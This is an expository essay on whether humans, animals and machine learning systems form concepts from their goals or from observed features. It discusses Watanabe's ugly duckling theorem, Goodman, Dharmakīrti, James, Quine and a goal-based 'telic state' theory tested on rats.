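# Whether learning systems acquire concepts through goals or through empirical features

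## The question and the notions it uses

Concept formation is the process by which a person, an animal or a machine comes to treat different things as being of one kind. Philosophers have written about it since Aristotle, psychologists have studied it in the laboratory for well over half a century, and computer scientists now study it in programs that learn from data. People in all three fields disagree about whether a learner groups things by how they relate to its goals or by the features it observes, whatever its goals are.

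The words "weed" and "dandelion" illustrate the difference. A dandelion is a perennial plant of the daisy family, with yellow flower heads that turn into balls of tufted seeds. Somebody who knows this can identify a dandelion whether or not they like it. A weed is a plant that somebody does not want where it is growing. Philosophy Talk's *Is Being Human More Like Being a Weed than Like Being Water?* describes an alien botanist who knows everything about the biology of Earth's plants but cannot say which are weeds, since no biological characteristic separates them from other plants. She would also have to learn about gardening. The example probably overstates the case slightly, because many weeds are quick colonisers of disturbed ground, so the botanist could guess better than chance. But she could not work out from biology alone that a potato plant coming up among the carrots is a weed this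 year, even though potatoes were the crop last year.

On the goal-first view, learners form concepts to serve their goals, and the concepts get objective definitions later, if at all. On the feature-first view, learners form concepts from regularities in the features they observe and use them afterwards.

Amir, Niv and Langdon (2023), in *States as goal-directed concepts*, explain the concept "fire" through a goal: agents that want to be warm come to see certain things as alike because those things warm them. The view that concepts come from features is much older. Otsuka (2024), in *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts*, traces one form of it to Aristotle, in which the mind meets many individual humans, drops the differences in height and hair colour, and keeps what remains. *SNN-Based Online Learning of Concepts and Action Laws in an Open World* (2024)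 gives a version for machines, in which an artificial agent's concept of a thing is a bundle of features that occurred together, some weighted more than others.

Both sides can accept that people have concepts of both sorts. Psychologists call a category goal-derived when its members are grouped by a purpose, such as foods to eat on a diet, and taxonomic when they are grouped by shared features, such as birds. The disagreement is over whether goal-based concepts like "weed" are unusual or typical.

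### The terms

A concept is a mental or internal grouping that lets a learner treat different things as the same for inference or action. Someone with the concept of a dandelion can infer from a yellow flower head that a ball of seeds will follow. A gardener with the concept of a weed can pull up a plant without having to think it through again. Having a concept in this sense requires neither a definition nor words. *Varieties of Natural Concepts* (Hampton, 2024), a survey of the psychology of concepts, includes research on pigeons that learned to spot cancerous tissue in X-rays about as well as human pathologists. A concept has members, the things that fall under it, and content, the properties that decide what falls under it. Much of the argument about concepts is about their content.

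A feature is a property of the input that a learner can use to compare items, such as leaf shape when the items are plants. Leaf shape is a "given" feature if a programmer supplies a table with a column for it, and a "learned" feature if the program has to work it out from the pixels of a photograph.

"Goal" is harder to define because researchers use the word more and less strictly. In the broad sense, a goal is a ranking of outcomes that guides what an agent does. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, distinguish goals from desires because a desire may have no effect on behaviour. Amir, Niv and Langdon define the ranking mathematically as a preference between probability distributions over an agent's possible experiences, and they call the classes of distributions that a goal ranks as equally good "telic states". *Where do goals come from?* (2014) defines a goal more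 narrowly, as a set of states of the world that an agent wants to bring about by its own action. Merely trying to get more reward does not qualify under this definition. The broad sense suits this dispute better because some of the disputed cases are machines that learn from reward.

Goals can also be practical or epistemic. A practical goal concerns the agent's needs, such as a decent crop of lettuces, while an epistemic goal concerns predicting or explaining. Brigandt, in *Natural kinds and concepts*, takes scientists' concepts to serve epistemic goals. Practical and epistemic goals often occur together. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, mention an engineer who calculates where the moon will be in a few weeks in order to land a spacecraft on it. The calculation is epistemic and the landing practical, though they themselves contrast prediction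 and control with play, curiosity and care for others. The claim that goals shape concepts is bold if the goals are things like hunger, but close to a truism if they include wanting to know what will happen next. Whether prediction counts as a goal at all is also disputed.

An objective definition is a criterion of membership that people can apply without reference to anyone's purposes. "Weed" as gardeners use it has no such definition. The scientific definition does not help much, because the Weed Science Society of America, in *Do you have a weed, noxious weed, invasive weed or “superweed”?*, counts as a weed any plant that costs money, harms ecosystems, makes people or animals ill, or is unwanted where it grows. In the *Weeds Act 1959*, the British Parliament instead listed five "injurious weeds": spear thistle, creeping thistle, curled dock, broad-leaved dock and ragwort, but not the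 dandelion. An official can apply the list by recognising these species, without asking whether anyone objects to them. Parliament had a purpose in drawing up the list, and the minister can add to it, but the official does not need to consider that purpose to decide whether a plant is a curled dock.

An ontology is the set of kinds of things, properties and relations that a system uses to model its world. In computing the word often means, more specifically, a description of these kinds that people write for a program to use. The builders of expert systems, programs meant to reproduce the decisions of, say, a doctor, wrote down what experts told them as a hierarchy, in which blood vessels divide into arteries, veins and capillaries and each of these divides further. Otsuka notes that getting such knowledge out of the experts was one of the main obstacles in early AI research. According to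 Fumagalli, Bella and Giunchiglia (2019), people define the classes in these ontologies in formal logic so that programs can reason with them, whereas the classes in machine learning are just the bins into which a program sorts its inputs. A network that sorts photographs into a thousand bins may or may not have an ontology in the first, broader sense.

Goals and ontologies also depend on each other, which complicates the goal-first view, because an agent cannot have some goals until it has the relevant concepts. *What's a good ontology?* (2015) observes that nobody can give priority to civil rights without believing that they exist, or to exploring other planets before learning that there are any.

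### Four questions in one

"Do concepts come from goals or from features?" sounds like one question, but there are at least four in it:

- Order: which comes first in time, grouping by goals or grouping by features?
- Relevance: what decides which features count?
- Reference: what fixes the thing a concept is about?
- Merit: what makes a concept a good one?

Whether a learner starts from a goal or from features is a fact about that learner's history. A child whose father tells her to pull up the plants with jagged leaves groups weeds by their looks before she cares about the lettuces. Her father may have started from annoyance at whatever was crowding his seedlings and learned to recognise those plants later. Concepts also develop within communities. Hampton describes a path that starts with a cluster of similar things in one person's experience. The cluster acquires a name and a set of typical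 features that other speakers share, and research may eventually supply a definition.

Relevance arises because any two plants are alike in some respects and unlike in others. A common way to measure how far apart two items are, which Otsuka sets out, is to add up their differences feature by feature:

d(a, b) = Σ wᵢ · |xᵢ(a) − xᵢ(b)|

Here xᵢ(a) is the value of item a on feature i, and wᵢ is the weight of that feature. A dandelion is close to a marigold if petal colour has a large weight, but closer to thistles if the weight is on how fast a plant spreads. The formula works with any weights, so they have to come from outside it. They could come from the learner's purposes or from patterns in the data. Abel and Ho give an example in which purposes seem to set the weights. A driver who knows every bike path in town leaves them all out when planning a route, because cars cannot use them.

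The child's case shows that the order in which someone learns a concept is separate from what makes its features relevant. She started with a feature, jagged leaves, but it mattered only because her father wanted the plants gone.

A concept's reference is what it picks out, which can differ from what its owner believes. Hampton gives the example of someone who thinks snakes are slimy. On one account, this person has the wrong concept of a snake. On another, called externalism, the person has the right concept, because it refers to the animals that people call snakes, but has a false belief about them. Externalism suits "dandelion" fairly well. A gardener may be unable to tell the common dandelion from the red-seeded dandelion, but an externalist would say that botany still determines which one is in the lawn. "Weed" doesn't refer to a particular species. What counts as a weed is "in the eye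 of the beholder", according to UC Weed Science's *Weeds, Defined (mostly)*, a University of California article, and if a neighbour objects that he planted something on purpose, a botanist can't settle whether it is a weed. For an official applying the 1959 Act, however, the statute fixes the reference.

Establishing what a concept refers to does not establish its merit. Slater, in *Less Work for Theories Natural Kinds*, reports that scientific realists often use natural kinds, the groupings that supposedly exist in nature independently of us, to explain both what a successful classification is about and why it is useful. But a concept can do well in one of these respects and badly in the other. For example, "common dandelion" clearly refers to a species, but it is not much help to someone deciding which plants to pull up.

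Judging a concept's merit requires a standard, which depends on the aim. If the aim is to model the world, *What's a good ontology?* suggests accuracy and simplicity, meaning how often the model predicts correctly and how few parts it has. Other aims call for other standards. For example, Americans in the nineteenth century hoped to make rope from velvetleaf's fibres and called it American jute, but today it is a weed that plagues soybean crops, according to a review of the book *Lives of Weeds* excerpted in Organikos' blog post *Weed Is A Weed Is A Weed* (2023). A rope-maker who classified it as a crop and a soybean farmer who classifies it as a weed have both classified it well for their purposes, while its botanical classification depends on neither of them. Similarly, the government's guidance *Stop ragwort and other injurious weeds from spreading* describes the five plants in the 1959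 Act as of great importance to pollinators, so Parliament's concept of injurious weeds would be a poor guide for a beekeeper.

One person can therefore be feature-first about one question and goal-first about another without contradicting herself. The child, grown up, could say that she learned "weed" by sight, that her father's purposes determined which sights she learned from, and that the concept is good insofar as it helps protect the lettuces. Evidence about one question also need not settle another. An experiment showing that infants group things by appearance before they group them by use would be evidence about the order of learning, but not about the merit of a concept.

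### How engineers train machines

Machines are relevant to this dispute because engineers can control what a machine learns from more precisely than anyone can control what a child learns from. These machines are mostly neural networks, programs that use many adjustable numbers to turn an input into an output. Training changes those numbers a little at a time to raise or lower a measured quantity, called the training objective. *What’s a good ontology?* describes one common recipe, which adds a term for the model's errors to a term that penalises complexity and looks for the model with the lowest total. A representation is the internal state by which the network encodes an input, and researchers look there for anything resembling a concept. Three kinds of training matter to this question.

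In training on labelled examples, people supply the right answers. *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* gives a small example in which a learner sees 2, 14 and 8 marked with a plus sign and 3, 23 and 9 marked with a minus sign, and guesses that the concept is "even numbers". In machine learning, "concept" often means a rule like this, which includes some examples and excludes others. The grouping depends on the labels, so if the plus signs had marked numbers above ten, 14 would have been grouped with 23. Likewise, a network trained on photographs labelled "weed" and "crop" learns a grouping that reflects what some farmer wants, although the network itself has no interest in the harvest.

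Self-supervised learning does not use labels. The algorithm hides part of the data, such as the next word of a sentence or a patch of a photograph. The network predicts the hidden part from the rest, and the objective measures the error. Given enough pictures of meadows, a network could reduce its error by learning that jagged leaves tend to go with yellow flower heads, and nothing in the training would mark either as unwanted. A network that predicts text, however, will encounter the word "weed" in sentences that gardeners wrote, so their purposes can indirectly influence what it learns.

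In reward training, or reinforcement learning, a system receives a number after it acts, and the algorithm adjusts the system to collect more reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, by Amir and colleagues, uses the example of chess, with a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The designer typically also gives the program a description of the board that specifies which piece stands where, whose turn it is and whether the king has moved. This description supplies most of the ontology, so the program's success is little evidence of where concepts come from. For messier tasks, such as a robot learning to move in unfamiliar surroundings, engineers often let a deep network find a suitable representation. A weeding robot whose only reward was the weight of the harvest would be a purer test, since nobody would have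 told it which plants were weeds.

In practice, developers mix these methods. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, first learn to predict text. Amir and colleagues note that reward training has since enabled them to learn mathematical reasoning. When such a model has a concept, finding out which part of the training produced it may take a lot of work.

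## The argument that similarity depends on purposes

According to the main philosophical argument for the goal-first view, the weights in the distance formula come from the learner's goals. The argument has three premises:

1. Any two things have exactly as many properties in common as any other two.
2. A learner can therefore group things only if it counts some properties more than others.
3. Its goals determine which properties it counts more.

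If all three premises are true, a learner's concepts depend on its goals. The first has been proved, though it sounds absurd, and the second follows fairly directly from it. Most of the disagreement is about the third.

### The ugly duckling theorem

The physicist Satosi Watanabe published the proof in 1969. He named the theorem after Hans Christian Andersen's story because it seems to imply that an ugly duckling and a swan are just as similar to each other as two swans are.

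If we treat a property as the class of things that have it, whiteness is the class of white things. In a world that contains only two swans, A and B, and a duckling, D, each bird is either in a class or out of it, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible classes: the empty one, {A}, {B}, {D}, {A, B}, {A, D}, {B, D} and {A, B, D}. Someone with no prior opinion about which classes are sensible has to admit all eight, and every pair of birds then shares exactly two of them.

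| Pair | Classes that contain both |
|---|---|
| The two swans | {A, B} and {A, B, D} |
| Swan A and the duckling | {A, D} and {A, B, D} |
| Swan B and the duckling | {B, D} and {A, B, D} |

The same reasoning works for any number of things, n. A class that contains two particular things can include or leave out each of the other n − 2. That gives 2^(n−2) such classes out of 2^n in total, so any two things share a quarter of all the classes. With ten birds, that is 256 classes out of 1,024.

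Any two things also differ in the same number of ways. Of the possible classes of n things, 2^(n−2) contain the first thing but not the second, and another 2^(n−2) contain the second but not the first. If the features in the distance formula are all the possible classes, and every weight is 1, the distance between any two things is therefore 2^(n−1). In the world of three birds, the distance is 4 for every pair.

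The pair {A, D}, a swan and the duckling, can be defined by a property, even though it may look like an arbitrary list. Suppose that swan A hatched first, and call a bird "matched" if it is either both white and first or neither. Swan A is both and the duckling is neither, so they are matched. Swan B is white but not first, so it is not matched. "Matched" looks contrived because its definition uses "white" and "first". But someone who had grown up with the words "matched" and "first" could define "white" the same way, as either both matched and first or neither, so logic alone does not make one of these words more basic than the other.

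The philosopher Nelson Goodman had earlier invented a similar word, "grue". A thing is grue if somebody examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds dug up after that date. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, classed grue and the ugly duckling together as examples of a relativity that comes from logic and language.

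Goodman also gave a version of the duckling argument in "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1972). He counts 2^n − 1 classes because he leaves out the empty one. He concluded that calling two things similar explains very little unless the speaker specifies in what respect, and that the word "similar" is unnecessary once the speaker has done so. His best-known example is luggage at an airport. An onlooker may compare the bags by shape and colour, the pilot by weight, and the passengers by owner and destination, so which bags are most alike depends on who is comparing them and when.

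### Ways to resist the theorem

Most people would rather reject a premise than accept that a raven resembles a writing desk as much as it resembles a magpie. In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, Blumson considers the premises they could reject.

The argument works even in small finite cases, so the trouble does not come from there being infinitely many possible predicates ("is one year old", "is two years old" and so on). In Blumson's example of a die, six basic predicates, from "lands one" to "lands six", combine into 2^6 = 64 predicates about the number it lands on. A throw of two shares 16 of these with a throw of four, including "lands on an even number", and also shares 16 with a throw of five. This version also does not assume that properties are classes, so rejecting that assumption does not defeat it.

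Another option is to deny that every predicate corresponds to a property. Philosophers call this a sparse conception of properties, and Blumson argues that it is hard to make properties sparse by the right amount. If we remove only the properties that nothing has, such as being faster than light, any two things still share as many properties as before. If we keep only the most specific properties, each of which describes a thing completely, any two different things share none. Blumson argues that David Armstrong's influential theory, which allows "red and square" but not "red or square" or "not red", has the second problem, because it implies that each thing has at most one property.

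Blumson's own solution still counts shared properties but weights them by their naturalness or importance. In effect, Blumson accepts premise 2. The premise is strong because even leaving a property out of the count amounts to giving it a weight of zero. But "naturalness or importance" covers both sides of the dispute about premise 3. Naturalness would be a fact about the property, which a defender of the feature-first view could accept. Importance is usually importance to somebody, and Goodman called it "a highly volatile matter" that changes with context and interest.

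### Dharmakīrti on ignoring differences

Dharmakīrti, an Indian Buddhist philosopher of the sixth or seventh century, started from the opposite position to Watanabe's, in which all things are equally alike. He held that only individual things are real, that each is unique, and that no "cowness" is present in every cow. He then had to explain how people can use the word "cow". His predecessor Dignāga had proposed that words work by exclusion (*apoha* in Sanskrit), so that "blue" applies to a thing by ruling out everything that is not blue.

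Exclusion alone does not settle how to group things, because each thing differs from infinitely many others. Prueitt (2023), in *Apoha*, reads Dharmakīrti as answering that living beings ignore the differences that do not affect their goals. Someone who wants milk can ignore the differences between cows, since any of them will provide it. Prueitt expands one of Dharmakīrti's examples, in which an ascetic, a necrophiliac and a dog come across the same dead body. The ascetic sees a corpse to meditate on, the necrophiliac sees an object of desire, and the dog sees food. The dog ignores the difference between this body and the dead bird it ate yesterday, but that difference would matter a great deal to the ascetic.

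Each of these groupings depends on something the corpse can really do, so they are not arbitrary. A dog that took the firewood beside the corpse for food would stay hungry. The members of a group also don't need to look alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dharmakīrti* (2011) describes his example of several different plants that all bring down a fever, although nobody can point to a shared feature that explains why. Somebody with a fever has a reason to group these plants, but somebody who only compared leaves and flowers probably never would. Researchers have since turned this account into a formal model of how goals divide up experience.

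Scholars disagree, however, about whether Dharmakīrti was a pragmatist at all. Much of the dispute is about the Sanskrit term *arthakriyā*, which comes from his test that a thing is real if it has the power to bring something about. Some commentators explained this power through human aims, such as fire's power to heat one's food, and some modern scholars have concluded that, for him, things are whatever people use them for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Dharmakīrti* call this reading highly unlikely. Dharmakīrti often had purely physical or biological powers in mind, such as a seed's power to produce a sprout whether or not anybody wants one. The main entry allows that he was a pragmatist about justification, in that someone who thinks she has seen a vase can confirm it by finding that the thing holds water, as she wished. But it denies that he was a pragmatist about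 truth. Tibetan scholars had a similar dispute.

The two readings conflict less than they seem to. The encyclopedia's denial is mainly about what makes a thing real, while Prueitt's claim is about which real things a living being will treat as the same. Premise 3 depends only on Prueitt's claim. That claim also has direct textual support, since Dharmakīrti wrote that people apply particular words for a particular purpose, and that if several things fulfil the purpose, the word should cover them all.

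But goals matter less in the encyclopedia's account of how groups form. Various blue things cause images in a person's mind, the images cause the same judgement, "this is blue", and the person groups the things because of that shared judgement. Long-standing habits help, but the person need not want anything blue. Even Prueitt gives habit a large role. In another of Dharmakīrti's examples, a man who sees his father approaching thinks "my father is coming" rather than "my teacher is coming", although both are true, perhaps just because he has known him as a father all his life. Dharmakīrti therefore offers good support for the claim that goals can supply the weights, but weaker support for the claim that they always do.

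### James on essences

William James states a more sweeping version of premise 3 in the chapter on reasoning in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). He argues that everything has endlessly many properties, none of them absolutely essential to it. Vermilion is a compound of mercury, but it is also red, heavy, expensive and from China. The paper James is writing on is a surface for writing, but it would be fuel if he needed to light a fire and had nothing else. It is also one furlong east of a certain stone in his neighbour's field, a description that is equally true but useful to hardly anyone.

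In James's view, people call one of these properties the essence because it matters so much to their interests that they can neglect the rest. He therefore calls classification and conception "purely teleological weapons of the mind", meaning that they are directed at an end. An officer in charge of an army's food thinks of a man as something that eats so many pounds a day, a general thinks of him as something that marches so many miles, and a chair-maker thinks of him as something with a certain shape.

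James expects the reader to object that the paper is really just paper, and that its being combustible is incidental. He answers that this description serves a purpose too, such as naming the thing or selling it. Some objects, like ink and butter, matter to people in the same way so constantly that the usual description comes to seem the only true one. He adds that people have to be selective because they can do only one thing at a time and must attend to whatever bears on it. A god running the entire universe at once could see every aspect of everything without emphasising any.

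His examples show that people's purposes affect which description they use, but they don't show that purposes form concepts. James already has the concepts of fuel and of a writing surface when he decides how to think of the paper. The general already recognises men before he counts how far they can march. A feature-first theorist can accept all these cases and say that purposes select from concepts the learner built up in some other way. To rule this out, the goal-first side needs to show that nothing else could have supplied the weights when those concepts were being built, and there are at least three other candidates.

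### Innate standards

W. V. Quine argued in "Natural Kinds" (1969) that some standards of similarity must be innate. A child learning the word "yellow" from examples has to find some things more alike than others. If everything seemed equally similar to her, she could not learn from any number of examples what else to call yellow. So she cannot have learned all her standards of similarity from examples. Other animals need such standards too, because to learn from a bad experience, an animal must treat some later situations, but not others, as similar to it.

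Quine used natural selection to explain why inborn standards of similarity should lead to true predictions. Animals whose sense of similarity misled them tended to die before they could breed, so the survivors' descendants have standards that work fairly well. James quotes a fitting example from the naturalist George Romanes. Terns and gannets dive from a height into water, but never onto land or ice. They must somehow distinguish solid surfaces from liquid ones, and Romanes thought simple groupings like this form without deliberate comparison.

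A goal-first theorist can reply that this only places the goals earlier, in evolution. Natural selection favoured judgements of similarity that helped animals to eat, escape and breed, rather than accurate ones in general. Quine himself noted that colour strongly affects human judgements of similarity because it is useful for finding food, although it matters little in fundamental physics. A bird that sorted surfaces by chemical composition would group ice with water, and might die diving onto a frozen lake.

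Needs did shape the weights, but defending the argument with this reply concedes a good deal to feature-first theorists. Natural selection is not an agent and does not rank outcomes, so it has no goals in the relevant sense. The infant does not have to want fruit to find red things alike. If her ancestors' survival is enough to make her concepts goal-dependent, then a learner can have goal-dependent concepts without having the goal, which most feature-first theorists could accept.

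### Clusters in the world

The second candidate is the world itself, where many properties occur together, such as a dandelion's jagged leaves and yellow flowers. A learner who groups things by such properties can notice a few of them and predict many others.

Goodman's way of counting ignores how many properties the same birds share. In the world of three birds, suppose that the two swans have white feathers, long necks and large wings, and the duckling has none of these. Because the three properties belong to the same two birds, they make up a single class, {A, B}, which counts for no more than {A, D}. A learner who counted the properties separately would find the swans more like each other than like the duckling. This also gives some classes more weight than others, but the weights come from how many observed properties coincide, so the learner doesn't need a goal.

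Some writers on artificial intelligence make the point more precise by treating a category as a code. A speaker who says "dandelion" sends a short message from which the listener can infer the leaves, flowers and sap. One can calculate how much better one code is than another. Suppose a player has to guess the number on a die and is penalized by the square of her error. If she knows nothing, her best guess is 3.5 and the average penalty is about 2.92. If a friend tells her whether the number is odd or even, she guesses 3 or 4, and the average penalty falls only to 2.67. If he instead tells her whether it is low (one to three) or high (four to six), she guesses 2 or 5, and it falls to 0.67. Both messages eliminate half the possibilities, and all four labels are among Blumson's 64 equally good predicates, but "low" and "high" are much better for this game.

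This is a strong answer to anyone who concludes from Watanabe's theorem that people may draw categories wherever they like. A gardener who decides to call nettles lettuce will still be stung by them. Someone who prefers an odd category for its own sake can use it, but he will make worse predictions and mislead anyone who takes his words in their usual sense.

Defenders of the goal-first view reply that the rules of the game determined which message was more useful. If the player had been betting on odd or even, the first message would have been perfect and the second not much use. Defenders of the code argument largely concede this. They accept that an agent's values can determine what it wants to predict, and claim only that the data then determine where the boundaries should go. For example, anyone who cares about human health has reason to group cyanide with hemlock, while a chemist with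 no interest in living things would have little reason to do so. Once someone does care, the facts determine which substances belong in the group. A list of poisons for dogs has to include chocolate, whatever the owner would prefer.

The world also contains more than one set of clusters. Lettuce and dandelions are fairly close relatives in the daisy family, and both leak milky sap when cut. A botanist therefore has good reason to group them, as a gardener does to treat them as opposites. James calls classification purely teleological, but a few pages later he adds that properties "hunt in couples", so that finding one is a sign of another. Without such regularities, picking out a property that mattered would be pointless, because nothing would follow from it. His "purely" is therefore too strong, since on his own account purposes select a property and the world determines what the thinker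 can infer from it.

A bolder version of the cluster argument would give purposes an even smaller role. In this version, a learner that hasn't been told what to predict searches its raw data for summaries that explain why many different observations go together, and it uses those summaries as its features. If this works in general, the data supply most of the weights, and goals only influence which of the resulting concepts the learner uses. The ugly duckling theorem cannot settle whether it works, because that is an empirical question.

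### Simplicity

The last candidate is simplicity. Perhaps "white" counts for more than "matched" because it is easier to describe. *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (Imafuku, 2025) makes this idea mathematical by representing classes with computer programs that generate them and giving shorter programs more weight. In one version, a program of length L bits gets a weight of 2^(−L). For example, if the only program for "the two swans" were 3 bits long and the only one for "swan A and the duckling" were 10 bits long, the first class would count 2^7 = 128 times as much as the second.

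The similarity of two things then depends on how much it costs to add the second to a class that contains the first:

cost of adding y to x = −log₂ [M(x, y) / M(x)]

Here M(x) is the total weight of all the programs whose classes contain x, and M(x, y) is the total for those whose classes contain both x and y. A low value means x and y are similar. If most of the weight on classes containing swan A belongs to classes that also contain swan B, the value for adding swan B is low.

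Imafuku also includes a setting for how strongly program length counts, which he compares to temperature in physics. At very low temperatures, only the shortest programs matter. As the temperature rises without limit, differences in length stop mattering and everything becomes equally similar again. Dropping the lengths and counting all classes equally gives Watanabe's original result. A preference for simplicity therefore makes some things more similar than others, without anyone's purposes appearing in the formula.

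However, the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Imafuku measures lengths on one fixed machine. On a machine with "matched" and "first" built in, "white" would need the longer program. Mathematicians have shown that switching between general-purpose machines changes the shortest lengths by no more than a fixed number of bits. That number matters little for very long descriptions, but it can easily be larger than the gap between 3 bits and 10.

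Here a goal-first theorist can say that purposes determine the language. People tend to have short words for what they often need to mention, as gardeners do for weeds. This is plausible for words, but much less plausible for whatever a brain uses before it learns words. An infant's nervous system may register white more easily than "matched" because of how her eyes work, and in that case simplicity depends on Quine's innate standards. A theorist could also call economy a goal, since a creature with a small brain needs short descriptions. But needing short descriptions is different from ranking outcomes by how short the descriptions are, which few creatures do.

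### What the argument leaves open

The first two premises establish that a learner needs some weighting of features. Goals can supply one, most plausibly in cases like poison and weeds, whose members have little in common apart from their effect on somebody's interests. But the argument does not establish that goals supply every weighting, let alone that they come first. An infant could start with inborn standards of similarity, group things by colour and shape for months, and only later acquire goals that make her weight those features differently. Experiments are needed to find out which features infants actually use to group things.

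There is also reason to doubt that goals come first in every case. Wanting to be warm involves treating many different evenings by the fire as outcomes of one kind. But the theorem applies to evenings too, and two warm evenings share no more properties than a warm one and a freezing one. An agent therefore seems to need some weighting of properties before it can have the goal. A goal-first theorist can answer that the agent groups the two evenings just by ranking them as equally good, and that they need no other resemblance. That may be enough for evenings the agent has already had, but to want another one, it must recognise a new evening as like the old ones in the right respect. Nerve endings that respond to heat could make this recognition possible, but then the agent's first weights would come from its body, and its goals would build on them.

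## Goals as a way of dividing up experience

Two evenings by the fire might belong together simply because the agent likes them equally well. Amir and colleagues, inspired by Dharmakīrti, built a mathematical theory on this idea in 2023 and have extended it since. Their theory starts with everything the agent sees and does over a stretch of time, not with things like fires to be sorted by use. It uses the goal to sort those stretches into groups. These groups are the agent's states, the situations it tells apart when deciding what to do.

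### From goals to states

An experience, in this theory, is a finite sequence of observations and actions:

h = o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₙ, aₙ

For a rat in a maze, the actions might include turning left, and the observations might include running into a wall or smelling food. An experience is a sequence of such actions and observations, and H is the set of all experiences. The same behaviour can lead to different experiences on different days, so the theory compares probability distributions over experiences. Δ(H) is the set of all these distributions. One of them might describe a rat that finds food on seven runs out of ten.

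A goal g ranks the distributions. If A is at least as good as B by that goal, and B is at least as good as A, the two are equivalent, which mathematicians write as A ~g B. As long as the ranking is consistent, every distribution falls into exactly one group of equally good ones. The set of all the groups is

S_g = Δ(H)/~g

where the slash means "divided into groups by". Each group is a telic state. A hungry rat divides its runs through the maze by how likely they are to end at food. When the same rat is thirsty, it divides the same runs by how likely they are to end at water.

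Amir and colleagues give a simpler example, in which single experiences stand in for distributions. Someone wants to walk to the park and can take any of six routes. If she only cares about getting there, all six are equally good and form one telic state. If she also wants a coffee on the way, the same routes split into two states, those that pass her favourite café and those that don't.

Standard reinforcement learning works in the opposite order. Like the chess program, it starts with states and then assigns rewards to them. Amir and colleagues trace this order to the sharp distinction that Western philosophers since Hume have drawn between facts and values. In their theory, maximizing reward is one goal among many.

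Amir and colleagues expect the difference to matter most in tasks that require a long memory. Suppose a rat gets food only after visiting ten places in order, each within a time limit of the last. Describing this task with ordinary states requires recording which places the rat has already visited, which gives 2^10 = 1,024 combinations even without tracking the time limits. With telic states, every run that meets the conditions belongs to one state, and the rat can ignore any other differences between those runs. They therefore predict that agents with telic states would learn such tasks faster. But they assume that the rat already has a sufficiently detailed representation of its own goal, and a rat that had one would already know most of what it needed to learn.

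### How an agent reaches a better state

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action, given what has happened so far. In a fixed environment, each policy produces one distribution of experiences, so an agent can improve by changing its policy until that distribution falls in the telic state it wants. The theory measures how far it has to go with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another:

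D(P‖Q) = Σ P(h) · log₂ [P(h) / Q(h)]

Suppose the walker picks one of her six routes by rolling a die, and two of them pass the café. She would like to pass it every time. The nearest distribution to her present one that achieves this gives each café route a probability of 1/2. The distance is 2 × 1/2 × log₂(1/2 ÷ 1/6) = log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. This distance is also a measure of how unlikely she is to get what she wants by luck. If she keeps rolling the die, the chance that N walks in a row all pass the café is (1/3)^N, or about 2^(−1.58N).

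The learning rule repeatedly moves the policy a small step towards the nearest distribution in the desired state:

θ_new = θ_old − η · ∇D(P*‖P_θ)

Here θ stands for the adjustable numbers that determine the policy, P_θ is the distribution the policy produces, P* is the nearest distribution in the desired state, and η sets the size of the step. The symbol ∇ gives the direction in which the distance grows fastest, so subtracting it shortens the distance. In the example, each step makes both café routes a little more likely without favouring either, because the goal doesn't distinguish between them.

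Real agents can't detect tiny differences in probability. *Learning telic-controllable state representations* (Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin, 2024) therefore adds a threshold, ε, below which the agent ignores a difference, and a limit, δ, on how far the agent can change its policy in one step. A large ε gives the agent few states to track, but a better state may then be too far from its current policy to reach. A small ε gives it more states to track but makes the next one easier to reach. Chess players face a similar trade-off. The goal "checkmate the king" is of little use to a player choosing an opening move, because she can't plan that far ahead, but "control the centre" divides the positions she can reach into better and worse ones.

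Their algorithm looks for states the agent cannot reach and inserts an intermediate state on the way to each. In their example, an animal in a corridor wants to reach food and avoid a place where it gets a puff of air. When the food moves further away, the algorithm adds a stopping point that the animal can reach first, and ranks it between the animal's present state and the food. The algorithm therefore changes the goal as well as the states. An agent's abilities can shape its goals, so goals are not the only starting point even within the theory.

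The threshold also causes a technical problem. Suppose ε is 10 percentage points, and three policies take the walker past the café on 30%, 38% and 46% of her walks. She cannot tell 30% from 38%, or 38% from 46%, but she can tell 30% from 46%. So she can't sort the policies into separate groups just by whether she can tell them apart. Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin avoid this in the corridor example by using fixed cut-off points, but somebody has to choose them, and wanting more of something doesn't determine where they go.

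### Fitting a goal to rats

Amir and colleagues tested the theory on rats doing a well-studied task. A rat sniffed an odour at a central port, then poked its nose into a well on the left or right to get sugary liquid. One odour meant that only the left well would give liquid, another that only the right well would, and a third that either would. During each block of trials, one well gave more liquid than the other or gave it sooner. The rats got no signal of which well was better, and the arrangement changed between blocks.

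The researchers assumed that each rat's goal was a weighted sum of three differences:

g(h) = β₁ · (big amounts − small amounts) + β₂ · (short delays − long delays) + β₃ · (right pokes − left pokes)

For each rat, the researchers looked for the weights that gave its actual behaviour the highest average score per trial, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. They then did the same for simulated rats that met the same odours and payoffs but chose wells at random. The real rats had significantly larger weights on big amounts and short delays than the simulated rats did. Weights on the right-hand well did not differ significantly between the two groups.

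This result is less informative than it may seem, because the score is a weighted sum and the best weights are therefore always proportional to the differences themselves. A rat that averaged a surplus of 0.3 big amounts and 0.4 short delays per trial, with no preference for a side, would get weights of 0.6, 0.8 and 0, which are those averages doubled. And since the squares of the weights must add up to 1, the weights cannot all be zero, so the method would assign a goal even to a rat that chose at random.

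The analysis is also not evidence that the rats' concepts came from their goals. The researchers supplied the categories "big amount" and "short delay", and calculated the telic states from the fitted goal, which defines them. They did not separately measure which experiences the rats treated as alike. A rat that first learned to tell large drops from small ones by taste and sight, and only then came to prefer the large ones, would have behaved the same way and received the same weights.

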